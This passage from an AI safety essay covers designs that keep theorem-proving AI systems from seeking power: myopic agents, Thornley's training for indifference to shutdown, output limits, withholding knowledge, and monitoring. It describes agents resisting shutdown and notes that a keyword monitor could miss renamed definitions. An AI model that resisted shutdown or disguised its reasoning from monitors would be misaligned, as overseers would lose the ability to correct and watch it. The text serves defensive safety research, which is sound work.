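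This works only if the agent believes that opening the door ends its reward. If it mistakenly thought later events outside would affect its score, it would have a reason to influence them. Cohen and his co-authors designed the agent to favour explanations that need less memory, and proved that it becomes unambitious in the limit under their assumptions. They give only informal arguments about its behaviour before then, and they acknowledge that the design isn't practical.

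Elliott Thornley and colleagues try to remove an agent's preference for running longer. The problem, as Thorstad describes it, is that an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on has a reason to stop anyone from pressing its off button. This follows from six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning that Thornley listed in 2024, including that the agent doesn't mind interference with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent acts on its preferences between the possible results.

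Thornley and colleagues' *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) tests a training method in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can affect how long it runs. The method rewards the agent for the coins it collects as a fraction of the most it could have collected in the time it chose. It reduces the reward if the agent has already chosen the same length in a series of runs.

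For example, suppose an agent does two runs, chooses a short or long length for each, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets a reward of 1 for a good first run. A good second run gets 1 if its length differs from the first, but only 0.5 if the length is the same. An agent that always chooses the long run can get 1.5. An agent that chooses each length half the time can get 1.75 on average, which is the best possible. Training therefore favours collecting coins well at either length without preferring either one. The hope is that such an agent won't give up coins to prevent a shutdown.

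The main objection is that an agent may learn this in a grid world and behave differently elsewhere. The method also requires a fair score for each length. A designer can count the coins within reach there, but nobody knows in advance how much progress a prover could make on an open problem in an hour.

Restricting a system to narrow outputs, such as a verifier's yes or no, limits its influence regardless of its knowledge or goals. The main objection is that people usually want the proof too, and often want help with the question.

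These restrictions have an advantage over withholding theorems, because a better prover doesn't automatically undo them. An agent that derives the majority theorem still gets no reward after the door opens. But a more capable agent might find a fault in the room that its designers missed.

### Blocking each step

The table compares ways to block each of the five steps between the axioms and a system that seeks power.

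| Step | What could block it | Evidence that this works | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Deleting decision theory and the mathematics it needs | Poor, since the theorems follow from very basic mathematics | Little if only decision theory goes, but most of mathematics if the deletion is thorough |
| Selection | Deleting definitions and examples, and having people choose every question | Indirect, since conjecture programs depend heavily on their starting concepts and scoring rules | Help with decision theory, and the system's own ideas about what to study |
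| Self-location | Withholding facts about computers, people and the system | Good for keeping facts out of training, but poor once a prompt supplies them | Most work that involves people or machines |
| Disposition | Rewarding only valid proofs, using short episodes, or training for indifference to running time | A proof about an idealised agent and tests in small grid worlds | Long projects, and tasks whose progress is hard to score |
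| Means | Removing tools and network access, and limiting outputs | Strong if the isolation holds, since a system can't use an action it doesn't have | Experiments, programming and detailed explanations |

Withholding facts is the best way to keep a system from working out its own situation, and isolation is the best way to keep it from getting the means to act. Withholding theorems mainly affects how the system chooses what to do, and has no effect on habits it learns from rewards.

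### Why withholding theorems might still help

Making a search more expensive is useful if it delays a system for long enough. For example, if a prover would need four months of searching to find the majority theorem and its operators replace it after three, the delay is long enough. The delay would shrink as computing became cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every year, a millionfold increase in the cost of the search would disappear in about twenty years. Better search methods could remove the increase sooner. Since provers can already solve some open problems cheaply, the delay may be negligible once somebody has stated the question.

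Withholding a subject may also make a prover less likely to apply it. A prover that has seen thousands of decision problems is more likely to treat a new problem as one of them. O'Brien and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. Training filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats often raised the models' scores, and the researchers suspect this was partly because even false text made the models more attentive to biology. If so, engineers who want to keep a subject obscure should leave it out rather than add warnings about it. The experiment used language models, though, and nobody seems to have tried it with a prover and decision theory.

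Withholding knowledge may also make a system easier to monitor. Rathi and Radford point out that an advanced model without knowledge of a dangerous subject would have to do much more of its reasoning in writing, where a monitor could read it. Similarly, a prover that rediscovered decision processes might have to write down many intermediate definitions. A monitor that searched for words such as "reward" would miss these definitions, because the prover would use its own names for them. The monitor would have to compare their structure with a list of known definitions.

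Developers can withhold a subject from a model without losing it. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a restricted database when it works for trusted users. Engineers could do the same with a prover by keeping decision theory in a separate library. A researcher who needed it could load the library into a temporary copy of the prover, save the finished proof and delete the copy. The original would start its next problem without having loaded the library.
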